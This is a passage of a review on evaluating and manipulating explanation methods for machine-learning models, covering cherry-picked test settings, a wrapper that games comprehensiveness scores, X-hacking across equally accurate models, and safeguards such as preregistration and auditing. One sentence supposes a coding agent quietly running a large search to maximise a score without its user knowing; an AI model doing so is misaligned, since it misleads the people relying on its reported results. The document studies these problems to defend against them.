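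inter-manipulation: choose a in A to maximise F(e, a) − Σ F(e′, a), summed over the rivals' explanations e′.

The inter-manipulation objective can favour settings that make an explainer's own score worse, as long as they hurt the rivals more.

In the experiments, A contained three sizes for the group of pixels removed at each step, three ways of replacing them (normal noise, uniform noise and blurring) and the option of normalising the attributions. That makes 18 combinations, few enough to try them all. The experiments used ImageNet and three collections of small images (MNIST, FashionMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST, which contains chest X-rays).

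Intra-manipulation lowered every explainer's score by about two thirds or more on every dataset. LRP's score on MNIST, for example, fell from 25.20 to 7.86. Part of this drop is probably only a change of scale, because doubling the group size halves the number of steps in the curve, and the area does not seem to be divided by the number of steps. In one manipulated setting for MNIST, all three scores were about 2.05 times their original values, as expected from halving the group size. Such a change makes scores look better or worse without affecting the comparison between explainers.

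The order of the explainers within one setting does not have this problem. The table gives the scores on PneumoniaMNIST.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each explainer ranks first under the settings chosen to favour it. But Saliency and KernelSHAP beat each other by only about 2%, and without standard errors for the 500 images, it is unclear whether either lead is real. LRP's fall from first place to a distant last is more convincing. Manipulation did not always work, as Saliency stayed ahead on FashionMNIST and ImageNet under all the settings chosen to favour its rivals.

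Tests with fewer settings leave less room to choose ones that favour an explanation. Wickstrøm and colleagues note that localisation tests, which check whether an attribution falls inside a marked region, usually have one setting or none, while removal tests have at least three. But the region marks the object, and a model may rely on something else.

### Ranking explainers across all the settings

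As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. Instead of choosing one setting, the evaluator ranks the M explainers under every setting in A, from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest, and averages:

mean resilience rank = (1/|A|) Σ_a rank(a)/M.

In a removal test, a low score is good, so a low rank is too. With three explainers, the result lies between 0 and 0.67, and an explainer ranked at random would average 0.33.

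| Explainer | MNIST | FashionMNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | ImageNet | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Saliency | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Saliency has the worst average rank on all four datasets, but it has the best score on three of them under the starting settings, which are common in the literature. A researcher who used only those settings would have recommended the explainer with the worst average rank.

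The evidence for a winner is much weaker. LRP and KernelSHAP differ by 0.02 overall, and their standard deviations across settings are 0.14 and 0.31. The results also contain a small error somewhere, because the three ranks for each dataset should add up to 1 but those for PneumoniaMNIST add up to 0.91.

The average depends on which settings are in the set A. If LRP wins with blurring and Saliency wins with noise, adding three more kinds of blur favours LRP, even though it makes the test look more thorough. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier, and that the method takes a lot of computation.

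An explainer's average rank also depends on which other explainers are compared. Suppose A beats B under one setting and B beats A under another, so their average ranks are equal. If adding explainer C makes the orders A, C, B and B, A, C, then A's positions are 0 and 1, while B's are 2 and 0. A now has the better average, although nothing about A or B has changed. Ranks from studies with different explainers are therefore not comparable.

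*Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) ranks explainers on each test and reports the mean, median and standard deviation of the ranks within groups of tests, such as those for faithfulness and robustness. Using ranks avoids adding scores on incompatible scales, but the settings within each test stay fixed, so the result can still depend on them.

### When a score becomes a target

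The model's owner can also raise a score by changing the model. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did this with two *ERASER* measures: comprehensiveness, which tests the model with the highlighted words removed, and sufficiency, which tests it with only those words. A computer can easily distinguish a review missing its most important words from an ordinary one, and the researchers used that difference to raise the scores.

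They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was an original review, only the highlighted words, or a review without the highlighted words. They then wrapped the classifier in a program that used the detector's answer:

1. If the text looks like an original review, return the classifier's usual output.
2. If it looks like highlighted words alone, return full confidence in the corresponding class.
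3. If it looks like a review with the highlighted words removed, return zero confidence in that class.

Suppose the classifier is 70% confident that a review is positive, and 40% confident after the highlighted words are removed. The explanation's comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. The wrapper replaces the 40% with zero, which raises the score to 0.7, the maximum possible for that review.

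The table gives the comprehensiveness scores on film reviews, where the explanation was the top 10% of words. Attention is an explainer that uses the weights a language model gives to each word while processing the text.

| Source of the highlights | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

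The classifier's performance on ordinary reviews and its explanations of them did not change. Even so, random highlights with the wrapper scored far higher than LIME without it. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average. It had little room to improve, because the classifier was already 85.8% confident when it saw only the highlighted words.

The wrapped model's confidence does fall when the highlighted words are removed, so comprehensiveness correctly describes its behaviour on altered text. But that behaviour isn't evidence about ordinary reviews, where the wrapper changes nothing. A high comprehensiveness score therefore can't prove that an explanation is correct, particularly when the person who benefits from the score also supplies the model.

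The experiment doesn't show that scores are inflated when nobody has manipulated the model, because an ordinary classifier has no detector to recognise the test. Without the wrapper, random words scored 0.01 and LIME 0.38, so the measure did distinguish an explainer from chance. The trick also can't be used in a comparison of explainers on a fixed model trained by someone else. A milder version could happen by accident, though. Hsia and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to add randomly masked texts to the training data so that the test inputs resemble what the model was trained on. The aim is sensible, but the added texts also change how the model responds to missing words, and could change the scores for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanations.

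Hsia and colleagues also beat EVAL-X, a test designed to detect a related trick in systems that highlight words first and then classify the text from those words alone. Such a system can encode the label in its choice of highlight, for example by highlighting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. EVAL-X trains a separate model on randomly masked texts and checks whether that model can predict the label from the highlights, which it should not be able to do from a lone full stop.

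The researchers highlighted the words in the review that were most typical, in the training data, of the class the classifier predicted. With 10 highlighted words, the EVAL-X model was 83.7% accurate, within the 10% drop the researchers allowed from the classifier's 92.5%. With 100 words, it was 92.4% accurate. The highlights used nothing about the classifier except its prediction, so they would have been the same if it had made that prediction from the length of the review.

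Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, looked for this effect on the public leaderboard of HotpotQA, where systems answer questions and select the sentences that support their answers. They asked people to rate the output of ten of these systems. The automatic scores, which compare the selected sentences with those that human annotators chose, agreed poorly with these ratings and became less informative the more often they were used. The study concerns how useful explanations seem to people, so it is only indirect evidence about tests of correctness.

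Optimising a score can be legitimate. Hsia and colleagues point out that benchmarks are meant to make people try to beat them, and that lowering the error rate on ImageNet required real advances in computer vision. A measure is a suitable benchmark if raising the score within the rules requires the improvement that people want. By this standard, Ra-NEM, the network that Møller and colleagues trained to do well on insertion and deletion, is a more legitimate attempt than the wrapper. Ra-NEM had to learn which pixels affected the output of a classifier it could not alter, whereas the wrapper changed the classifier and left the explanations unchanged.

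### Searching among equally accurate models

Changing a model to beat a test takes some effort, but datasets often allow many models with nearly the same accuracy, known as a Rashomon set. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone could search such a set for a model with a convenient explanation. The name comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports those that reach statistical significance.

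When someone searches for a model with a favourable explanation, every attribution can still be correct. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data. The models x₁, x₂ and 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ then make identical predictions. At (1, 1), with a zero baseline, their Shapley values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and each is correct for its own model. If x₁ is a protected characteristic, a company can deploy the model x₂ and truthfully report that the model doesn't use x₁. The report misleads readers if they conclude that x₁ is unrelated to the outcome, or that the company had no choice of model.

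Sharma and colleagues tested this on 23 tabular datasets with two possible outcomes. Their baseline was a random forest with default settings, and they called any model at least as accurate as this baseline "defensible". They first ran auto-sklearn for an hour on each dataset. This program tries many combinations of data preparation, model type and hyperparameters. They measured each feature's importance as its average absolute SHAP value over 100 inputs, and looked for defensible models in which the baseline's top feature was not among the top three.

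On about a third of the datasets, they found no model that beat the baseline and dropped the feature from its top three. On a similar share, almost every model that beat the baseline dropped it. Choosing one of those models is hardly manipulation, because the default random forest was the unusual one. The remaining datasets are the most worrying, since an analyst could pick a more accurate model that kept the feature in its top three or one that dropped it. An analyst could also choose the sign of an effect. On a heart disease dataset, greater height was associated with higher SHAP values in some models that beat the baseline, lower values in others, and neither in others still.

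The researchers then used Bayesian optimisation, as OptiLIME does for kernel widths, to search for models with both high accuracy and low importance for a target feature. They targeted the top four features of each dataset, 92 in total, and searched for up to 12 hours per feature. The Bayesian search was about three times as fast as random search on the features that it could manipulate. For 20 of the 92 features, neither search found a defensible model. When the goal was only to push the top feature out of the top three, the Bayesian search succeeded within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets. It took less than six minutes on 14 of these, and three seconds on one.

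The baseline makes these results look somewhat more alarming than they are. A model can beat a default random forest and still be clearly worse than the best model, so a reviewer who asked for near-best accuracy would reject some of the defensible models. The SHAP values also came from KernelSHAP with only 50 background rows, and a search for low importance favours models whose importance was underestimated by chance. Recalculating the chosen model's SHAP values with a larger background would remove the part of the gain that came from this underestimation.

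In simulations, Sharma and colleagues could flip a feature's SHAP values without losing accuracy when other features contained the same information, but not when the feature was its only source. They conclude that SHAP values cannot be manipulated at constant accuracy if all the features are independent. In practice, some manipulation is still possible with independent features, because people accept small differences in accuracy and a finite dataset cannot identify a single best model.

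Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, turn this vulnerability into a number. Among the models within a chosen tolerance of the best, let s(i) be the share that rank feature i among their top k features. Then

explanation hackability = 1 − max s(i), over all features i.

If the most widely shared feature is in the top k of only 40% of the models, hackability is 0.6. Woźnica and colleagues compared two programs that build models automatically, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. H2O's models disagreed more about features, so its users were more exposed to X-hacking. But the experiment limited H2O to 20 models and calculated importance differently for some of them, which may explain part of the gap.

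The measure can also give false reassurance. Woźnica and colleagues interpret a value of 0 as leaving no room for manipulation, but it requires only that the near-best models share one top-k feature. Suppose k is 2 and every near-best model has income in its top two, while the other feature is age in some models, savings in others and debt in the rest. Hackability is 0, yet an analyst can still decide whether age appears in the report by choosing among these models.

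Sharma and colleagues' experiments show that this takes few resources and is hard to detect, but they present no evidence that anyone has done it in practice. People can also select models that keep the same predictions but cause explainers to misrepresent the use of protected characteristics. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a detector for this problem.

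### A grid that decides which genes matter

The same choice can affect a result even when nobody is looking for a particular answer. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) trained 10,000 logistic regressions to tell tumour samples from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. Each model was trained with a penalty on large weights, which is stronger when the hyperparameter C is smaller. Bensmail tried 100 values of C, from 0.001 to 1,000, on each of 100 random divisions of the patients into training and test sets.

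The average accuracy was 98.4%, and strongly and weakly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 divisions for strongly penalised models and in none for weakly penalised ones. CCK was in the top 50 in 2 divisions for strongly penalised models and in 87 for weakly penalised ones. All the models within a division learned from the same patients, and the SHAP values of a given logistic regression have no random error here, so the differences between SHAP explanations came from the penalty.

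Biologists often train models over a grid of hyperparameter values, average the explanations and publish a list, or panel, of the top genes. Bensmail simulated this practice. Each simulated researcher took ten divisions of the data and a grid of ten values of C, averaged the 100 resulting explanations and reported the top 50 genes. The grids covered roughly a thousandfold range of C but had different centres. For each panel, Bensmail found the model in the grid whose top 50 genes matched it best. The table gives results for LIME.

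| Centre of the grid | C of the best-matching model | Share of 11 strong-penalty genes in the panel | Share of 4 weak-penalty genes in the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.033 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16% | 100% |

Across 350 simulated researchers, the centre of the grid had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the C of the best-matching model. Part of this correlation arises because the best match has to come from the grid. Choosing a random point on each grid would still give a correlation of about 0.7. The change in the selected genes is better evidence. When Bensmail moved the centre from 0.01 to 10 and kept the divisions of the data the same, 12 genes typical of weakly penalised models went from appearing in no panels to appearing in roughly 40% to 100% of them. The average accuracy of the models in the two grids differed by 0.06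 points.

This could affect which genes a laboratory studies next. Bensmail had each simulated researcher pick ten genes for follow-up, leaving out 25 that every kind of model reported. The lists from the two grids shared 2.4 genes on average. Without that exclusion they shared 6.8, so the disagreement is mainly about the genes that a researcher would consider new.

Averaging also meant that the published explanation did not exactly describe any of the models whose accuracy the researchers had measured. A typical panel shared 41 of its 50 genes with the model it matched best. For 43 of 50 researchers using an ordinary grid, the panel combined the genes of strongly and weakly penalised models more fully than any model they had trained.

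The strongly penalised models were more accurate in 96 of the 100 divisions, though the advantage was tiny. A researcher who chose the penalty that gave the highest accuracy would therefore have some reason for the choice, whereas researchers often choose the centre of a grid out of habit. The default value in scikit-learn, a popular software library, is C = 1, which is on the weakly penalised side in every division.

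The results cover one dataset and one kind of penalty. The simulation averages signed attributions, so opposite signs cancel, whereas many workflows average absolute values. Correlated genes are a plausible cause of the differences, as in X-hacking, but Bensmail does not claim to have proved it. The study does not show which panel is biologically right. Bensmail has applied for patents on the analysis method.

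A second experiment reconstructed a published study of resistance to radiation therapy and retrained its model on 20 random samples of the patients. Of the 50 genes in the averaged panel, the best-matching model had only 23 in its own top 50, and no gene was in the top 50 of all 20 models. The choice of patients to explain hardly mattered. Explaining one model on two separate groups of 40 patients gave top-50 lists with a Jaccard similarity of 0.887, while explaining two models on the same 40 patients gave 0.108. The disagreement between models did not come from the centre of a grid, and a different grid would not have reduced it.

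### Safeguards against deliberate and unnoticed selection

A person who searches 18 test settings for a win knows what result they want. Bensmail's simulated researchers were not looking for a particular result, but their grids still determined much of what they reported. A coding agent told to maximise a score may fall between these cases, because it can run a large search without its user knowing. The published result can look the same in all three cases, but a safeguard that works in one may fail in another.

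Publishing the code and data does little to expose a deliberate search for a favourable model. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that trains many plausible models and keeps the one whose predictions suit it. An auditor may read the documentation, query the model and even retrain it from the company's code and data without finding a problem, because the chosen model really does come from that code. The auditor can tell that the company departed from its plan only if the company registered in advance how it would search and choose. Chou and colleagues studied predictions rather than explanations, but their argument does not depend on what the company is selecting for.

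Preregistration works only if it comes before the search. Someone who already has the data can try every model first and then register the one they prefer. The plan also has to be specific. A plan such as "We will tune the hyperparameters by cross-validation" leaves most of the choices open, and Sharma and colleagues say a useful plan would need to cover the full range of models and hyperparameters in the search.

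Preregistration solves only part of the problem of unnoticed selection. It stops researchers from changing the test or the model after seeing the explanations, but it doesn't make their original choice any less arbitrary. If the simulated biologists had registered a grid centred at 10, they would have left out HMGCS2 just as reliably.

Reporting the settings is easier, and some researchers already do it thoroughly. Saifullah and colleagues, for example, list the hyperparameters of every measure in their benchmark of document models. This lets others repeat the test and try alternatives, but it doesn't reveal what the researchers tried and discarded. A paper on MNIST could truthfully state the group size, the use of blurring and the normalisation without mentioning that noise would have put LRP last.

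Reporting the results under every reasonable setting would reveal this and is the best remedy for unnoticed selection. It is weaker against deliberate selection, since a dishonest author can leave out the unfavourable runs. A reviewer with access to the data can partly make up for this. Sharma and colleagues suggest running an automatic search over plausible models, plotting a histogram of the resulting explanations and checking where the published one falls. An extreme value would be a reason to ask questions, though it could also be an honest result from an unusual model. The check has little power when the models are evenly divided, because if half give a feature a positive effect and half a negative one, a hand-picked positive effect will not look extreme.

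Ranking or averaging across settings limits how much anyone can gain from a single lucky choice, but the result still depends on which settings are included. Bensmail and colleagues averaged over a whole grid, and their results reflected the part of the range where they had placed most of its points. The Mean Resilience Rank has the same weakness, whether someone skews the set of settings on purpose or copies an unbalanced one from earlier papers. Publishing the results for each setting beside the average lets readers see when a few similar settings determine the outcome. For averaged explanations, Bensmail and colleagues also recommend reporting how much of the panel any single model contains and which hyperparameter value that model used.

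None of these measures deals well with the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built. It behaves normally on every ordinary review, and it would raise comprehensiveness even under a test registered in advance. Inspecting the code would expose it, and so would a benchmark that supplies fixed models and accepts only explanations from the entrants. Such a benchmark suits a competition between explainers but not an audit, where the auditor has to examine the model that the company actually uses.

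## Why there is no agreed error measure, and what has been proposed

A report on a classifier might give its accuracy as 94%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. Explanations usually lack comparable figures because researchers have not agreed on a loss function (a formula for measuring how wrong an explanation of a model is), and most explainers return attributions without a standard error or interval.

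The missing uncertainty estimate is easier to supply than the missing loss, since rerunning a randomised explainer gives a standard error. But the standard error doesn't replace the loss. For the model f(x) = x³ − 3x at x = 0, a line fitted between −3 and 3 has a slope of 2.40. Even if repeating the fit reduces the standard error to 0.01, the size of the slope's error still depends on what the slope should match.

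| What the slope should match | True value | Error of 2.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Best line between −3 and 3 | 2.40 | 0 |
| Derivative at x = 0 | −3 | 5.4 |
| Average change per unit from x = 0 to x = 3 | 6 | −3.6 |

The standard error describes only the error in the top row. A reader who wants the derivative would be off by 540 standard errors.

### Watson's case for severe tests

The best-known complaint about missing error rates comes from the philosophy of science. In *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, Watson (2022) argues roughly as follows.

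1. An explanation of a prediction is a causal claim. If a patient's heart rate explains a model's diagnosis, then some change to the heart rate would change the diagnosis.
2. We have evidence for a claim only if it has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. Watson takes this principle from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who calls such tests severe.
3. To know whether a test is severe, we need its error rates: how often it rejects a true claim (α) and how often it lets a false one pass (β).
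4. LIME, SHAP and similar tools don't provide error rates.

He concludes that we do not yet have good reason to trust their explanations, and that users have no principled way to choose between competing ones. Unlike the model, the explainer usually has no measured performance on test data.

An example shows what the third premise requires. Suppose someone claims that a feature does not raise the output. An attribution of 0.05 would be large enough to matter, and attributions from single runs of the explainer have a standard deviation of 0.10. To keep α at 5%, a test based on one run can reject the claim only if the attribution exceeds 0.164. If the true attribution is 0.05, this test rejects the false claim only 13% of the time. Averaging 25 runs lowers the threshold to 0.033 and raises the rejection rate to 80%. If the claim passes both tests, only the second result is much evidence for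 it.

The fourth premise is less true than it was. KernelSHAP now has a standard error, and LIME has a Bayesian version with intervals, though many users run neither. Watson himself lists exceptions, such as anchors, rules under which the prediction stays the same near the input with a stated probability. He adds that the formal guarantees of such methods often rest on heuristics or convenient assumptions. He also explains that ordinary regression formulas do not carry over to LIME and SHAP because their sampling, kernel weights and penalties are unusual, and that resampling would make both methods much slower.

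The third premise is harder to defend for explainers that have no random error. A gradient is the same on every run, so it has no sampling noise, but it can still be a poor guide to what happens further away. Watson accepts that standard errors would not fix this. He proposes checking how each weight and its standard error change with the radius of the neighbourhood, and would abandon a linear explanation that varies widely. The cubic model would rightly fail that check.

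A Bayesian might object to the accept-or-reject form of the second premise. Watson doesn't insist on this form and accepts posterior probabilities, as long as the procedure would detect errors.

The first premise raises the most serious difficulty, because it makes testing look too easy. Watson grants that if a model is fixed, deterministic and easy to query, finding the causes of its outputs is straightforward. For example, we can lower the heart rate in the input and see whether the diagnosis changes. This is a very severe test, and it doesn't need error rates from the explainer. But it tests a claim about how heart rate affects the diagnosis. An attribution of +0.3 can't be tested until someone decides which change in the output it predicts. Error rates are therefore useful only once the attribution has been turned into a definite claim.

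Claims about the patient are harder to test than claims about the model, because a disease can't be queried as a model can. Watson cites a proof by Shah and Peters (2020) about tests of whether two variables are related once others are held fixed. Any such test that limits false alarms to 5% will detect some real relationships no more than 5% of the time.

### Whether the measures agree with each other

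If the existing tests of correctness all measured the same quality, researchers could simply adopt one of them as the shared loss. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked this with methods that psychologists use on questionnaires and exams. They applied four explainers to a small image classifier that was 86% accurate. They added an edge detector, which never consults the classifier, and scored all five on 10,000 images with three measures:

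- the average drop in output when pixels are replaced in order from the highest attribution down (a larger drop is better);
- the average drop when pixels are replaced from the lowest attribution up (a smaller drop is better);
- the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the drop when only that pixel is replaced.

Reversing the order of removal nearly reversed the ranking of the explainers. Gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, ranked at or near the top when the highest-scored pixels were removed first, but last when the lowest-scored pixels were removed first. The edge detector did best on the lowest-first test. It gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that the classifier needs.

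The researchers also asked whether a measure ranks the explainers in the same order for every image. They used Krippendorff's α, which is unrelated to the α of a severe test:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement between rankings) / (disagreement expected by chance).

The statistic for agreement between images is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. The highest value was 0.48, which fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, and people who use the statistic often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The average scores over all 10,000 images had confidence intervals almost too narrow to see on a plot, but they were little help in predicting which explainer would do best on the next image.

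Low agreement between images may reflect real differences in how well explainers do on each image, rather than a fault in the measure. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses these checks, describes the ideal measure as one that ranks explainers in the same order for all images. That is ideal only if one explainer is better on every image. If an explainer does well on frogs and badly on trucks, an accurate measure should rank it differently for the two.

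The correlations between measures are better evidence, since both measures score the same explanation of the same image. The single-pixel measure had correlations of only 0.00 to 0.34 with highest-first removal. The two removal orders correlated at 0.11 to 0.77. If these are the raw scores, two tests of the same quality should correlate negatively, because a high score is good on one and bad on the other. The positive correlations probably arise because the classifier loses confidence in some images whichever pixels are removed first. Tomsett and colleagues studied one classifier and say their results show that such measures can be unreliable, not that they always are.

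*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) points out that explanations have no correct labels to compare against, and so neither do the scores that a measure gives them. Researchers therefore can't check whether a measure is valid (whether it captures the intended quality), only whether it is reliable. Their program, MetaQuantus, tests reliability in two ways. It first makes changes to the image or the model that are too small to alter the predicted class, which should leave the scores and the ranking of explainers much the same. It then makes changes large enough to alter the class, which should make the scores worse. The combined result runs from 0 to 1. The table shows some of the results for three explainers on ImageNet.

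| Measure | Combined result | Share of ranks unchanged after a small change to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion test | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Model randomisation | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Pointing game (is the top pixel on the object?) | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.34 |

With three explainers, a random reordering leaves a third of the ranks unchanged on average, so the faithfulness correlation's 0.34 is no better than chance. A measure that gave every explanation the same score would get a combined result of 0.5, because it would pass every check for steadiness and fail every check for responsiveness. The pointing game did this on handwritten digits when the researchers disturbed the model's weights.

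Hedström and colleagues also report that measures in the same category, such as faithfulness, resemble each other more than measures in different categories, and contrast this with Tomsett's results. The two findings are compatible because MetaQuantus compared how measures responded to disturbances, whereas Tomsett and colleagues compared the scores themselves. Two measures can be equally stable under disturbances without measuring the same thing. The similarity within categories also varied widely, and Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable measure need not be valid.

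Later evidence is mixed. In the 2026 benchmark of document models, some measures agreed moderately to strongly. But Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Azzolin and colleagues doubt that faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for networks that process graphs.

### Three choices in every measure

Shanklin and colleagues think researchers should expect these disagreements. They break a measure of correctness down into a choice of comparisons, a way to assess each comparison and a rule for aggregating the assessments:

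faithfulness(e) = aggregate, over comparisons x′, of assessment(f(x), f(x′), e),

where e is the explanation and x′ is an altered version of the input x.

| Measure | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x with a random change | squared gap between predicted and actual change in output | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | x with a random set of features replaced | the drop in output, paired with the sum of the attributions | correlation |
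| Comprehensiveness | x without the named features | how far the output falls | none needed |
| Sufficiency | only the named features | how well the output holds up | none needed |
| PGU | x with noise on the lower-ranked features | how little the output moves in either direction | average |

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why measures disagree. People might hold rival ideas of what correctness is, as they do with fairness. The measures might be imperfect instruments for the same quantity, like two thermometers that differ by a degree. Or everyone might share a general idea of correctness but leave open details that differ between measures. Shanklin and colleagues favour the third reason and call faithfulness "incompletely specified".

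Their main argument, which doesn't depend on the table, is that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and an attribution doesn't make one. "Income: 0.3, debt: 0.2" could be a prediction of how much the output would change, a ranking, or a selection of the features that matter most. Someone who names income as the reason for a decision could mean that income was necessary or that it was sufficient, and the max and min examples showed that a feature can be one without being the other. On this view, an evaluator should ask which claim people will take the explanation to make and test that claim, rather than look for one correct measure.

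This seems right about comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure different things, but it is less convincing for every choice in the table. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, the order of the explainers changed. It is hard to believe that anyone meant to make a claim about random colours, so the effect of replacement values looks more like a flaw in the measurement. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this, and say that such choices may reflect either a difference in what is measured or a flaw in the measurement.

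Their evidence for a shared idea of correctness also comes partly from how they selected the measures. They include only measures that compare the model's output at x with its output at other inputs, and then observe that all of them judge an explanation by those outputs. This selection excludes ROAR, which retrains the model. It also leaves out the rival idea that a correct explanation must describe the model's internal computation.

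If several measures are legitimate, a company can choose the one that makes its explanations look best and call the choice contextual. Shanklin and colleagues answer that the choice needs a justification from the setting, so their answer depends on how much a real setting can justify.

### What US credit rules settle

Their test case is the rejection notice in which a US lender must state its "principal reasons". According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation of Regulation B, which governs these notices, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and does not let the lender leave out a factor that was a principal reason. A merely plausible explanation would therefore not be enough. The regulator withdrew its 2022 guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026, but these requirements still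 apply.

The rules don't prescribe a method for finding the reasons, and a lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The interpretation gives two acceptable methods. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of applicants who just passed, or below the average of all applicants.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo, a bank that later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors, calculates each factor's Baseline Shapley value against an approved reference profile and reports the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this always selects the notice that scores best on a version of the faithfulness correlation, so anyone who uses the procedure is implicitly choosing that measure.

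The choice of reference can change the reasons in an explanation. Suppose a model's log-odds of default fall by 0.5 for each year of credit history and rise by 1 for each missed payment, and an applicant has 4 years of history and 3 missed payments.

| Reference | History, missed payments | Contribution of short history | Contribution of missed payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | 6 years, 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | missed payments |
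| All applicants | 8 years, 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | short history |
| A strong applicant | 12 years, 0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | short history |

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the passing score. The notice explains why the lender rejected the applicant instead of approving them, and one purpose of the law is to show people where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. Shanklin and colleagues' argument is good, but it is based more on the purpose of the notice than on the text of the rules, which also allow the average of all applicants as a reference.

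The law's purpose doesn't settle how to treat interactions between factors. In the earlier example, the Shapley value split the joint effect of a short history and heavy credit use between the two, so a notice limited to two reasons included neither, even if the credit-use figure was an error in the applicant's file. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it fails when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule to replace the Shapley ranking, but they say that a lender who uses it should justify doing so.

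### A definite loss, and the cost of checking it

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, take the opposite approach and fix both the claim and the loss. They study classifiers with two classes. In their framework, a local explanation consists of a region R_x around the input x and a simple classifier g_x that should imitate f inside that region. An example is "applicants with incomes below $30,000 and more than two missed payments are rejected". The local loss is the share of real cases in the region that g_x gets wrong:

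L(x) = Pr[g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R_x],

where x′ comes from the same population as the data. The user then chooses the largest error they would accept, γ, and the explainability loss is the share of inputs whose explanations reach or exceed it:

L_γ = Pr[L(x) ≥ γ].

They count bad explanations because the average local loss can hide them. If 5% of customers get explanations with a local loss of 0.4 and everyone else gets perfect ones, the average is 0.02. It is also 0.02 if every explanation has a local loss of 0.02. With γ = 0.1, the explainability loss is 5% in the first case and zero in the second.

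The explainability loss gives the field a measure it has lacked, one with a plain meaning that does not depend on replacing pixels with grey. Interpreting it still takes judgement, because a region that contains only x gives a loss of zero and explains nothing. The loss therefore has to be read together with the size of the region. The definition also allows an explanation to contradict the decision it is meant to explain. Suppose a lender approves 95% of applicants and gives everybody the explanation "all applicants are approved". Its local loss is 0.05, below a γ of 0.1, so the explainability loss is zero, although the explanation contradicts the decision for every rejected applicant. Requiring g_x to agree with f at x would prevent this. Shapley values don't fit the framework, since they have no obvious region or local classifier.

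Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg then ask whether outsiders could check this loss. Their auditor might be a group of rejected applicants who pool their letters. The auditor sees n randomly drawn cases with the model's decisions and explanations, but cannot query the model. To find out whether the explanation for x holds in its region, the auditor needs other cases that fall in the same region. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region that the explainer uses. They prove that for any auditing method, there are a classifier and an explainer for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if

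n ≤ c₀ / (ε·λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where ε is the larger of the two error tolerances and c₀ and c₁ are constants. The theorem assumes tolerances below 1/48, γ below 1/3 and data that are not concentrated on a few repeated values. For small ε, the number of cases grows roughly as 1/λ. They also give an auditing method that succeeds with a number of cases that grows at the same rate.

Small regions therefore require a lot of data, and regions shrink quickly as the number of features grows. If a region covers half the range of each feature, and the features are independent and evenly spread, it contains 1 case in 1,024 with 10 features and about 1 in a million with 20. With 20 features, an auditor who has a million cases would expect to find only about one in any given region.

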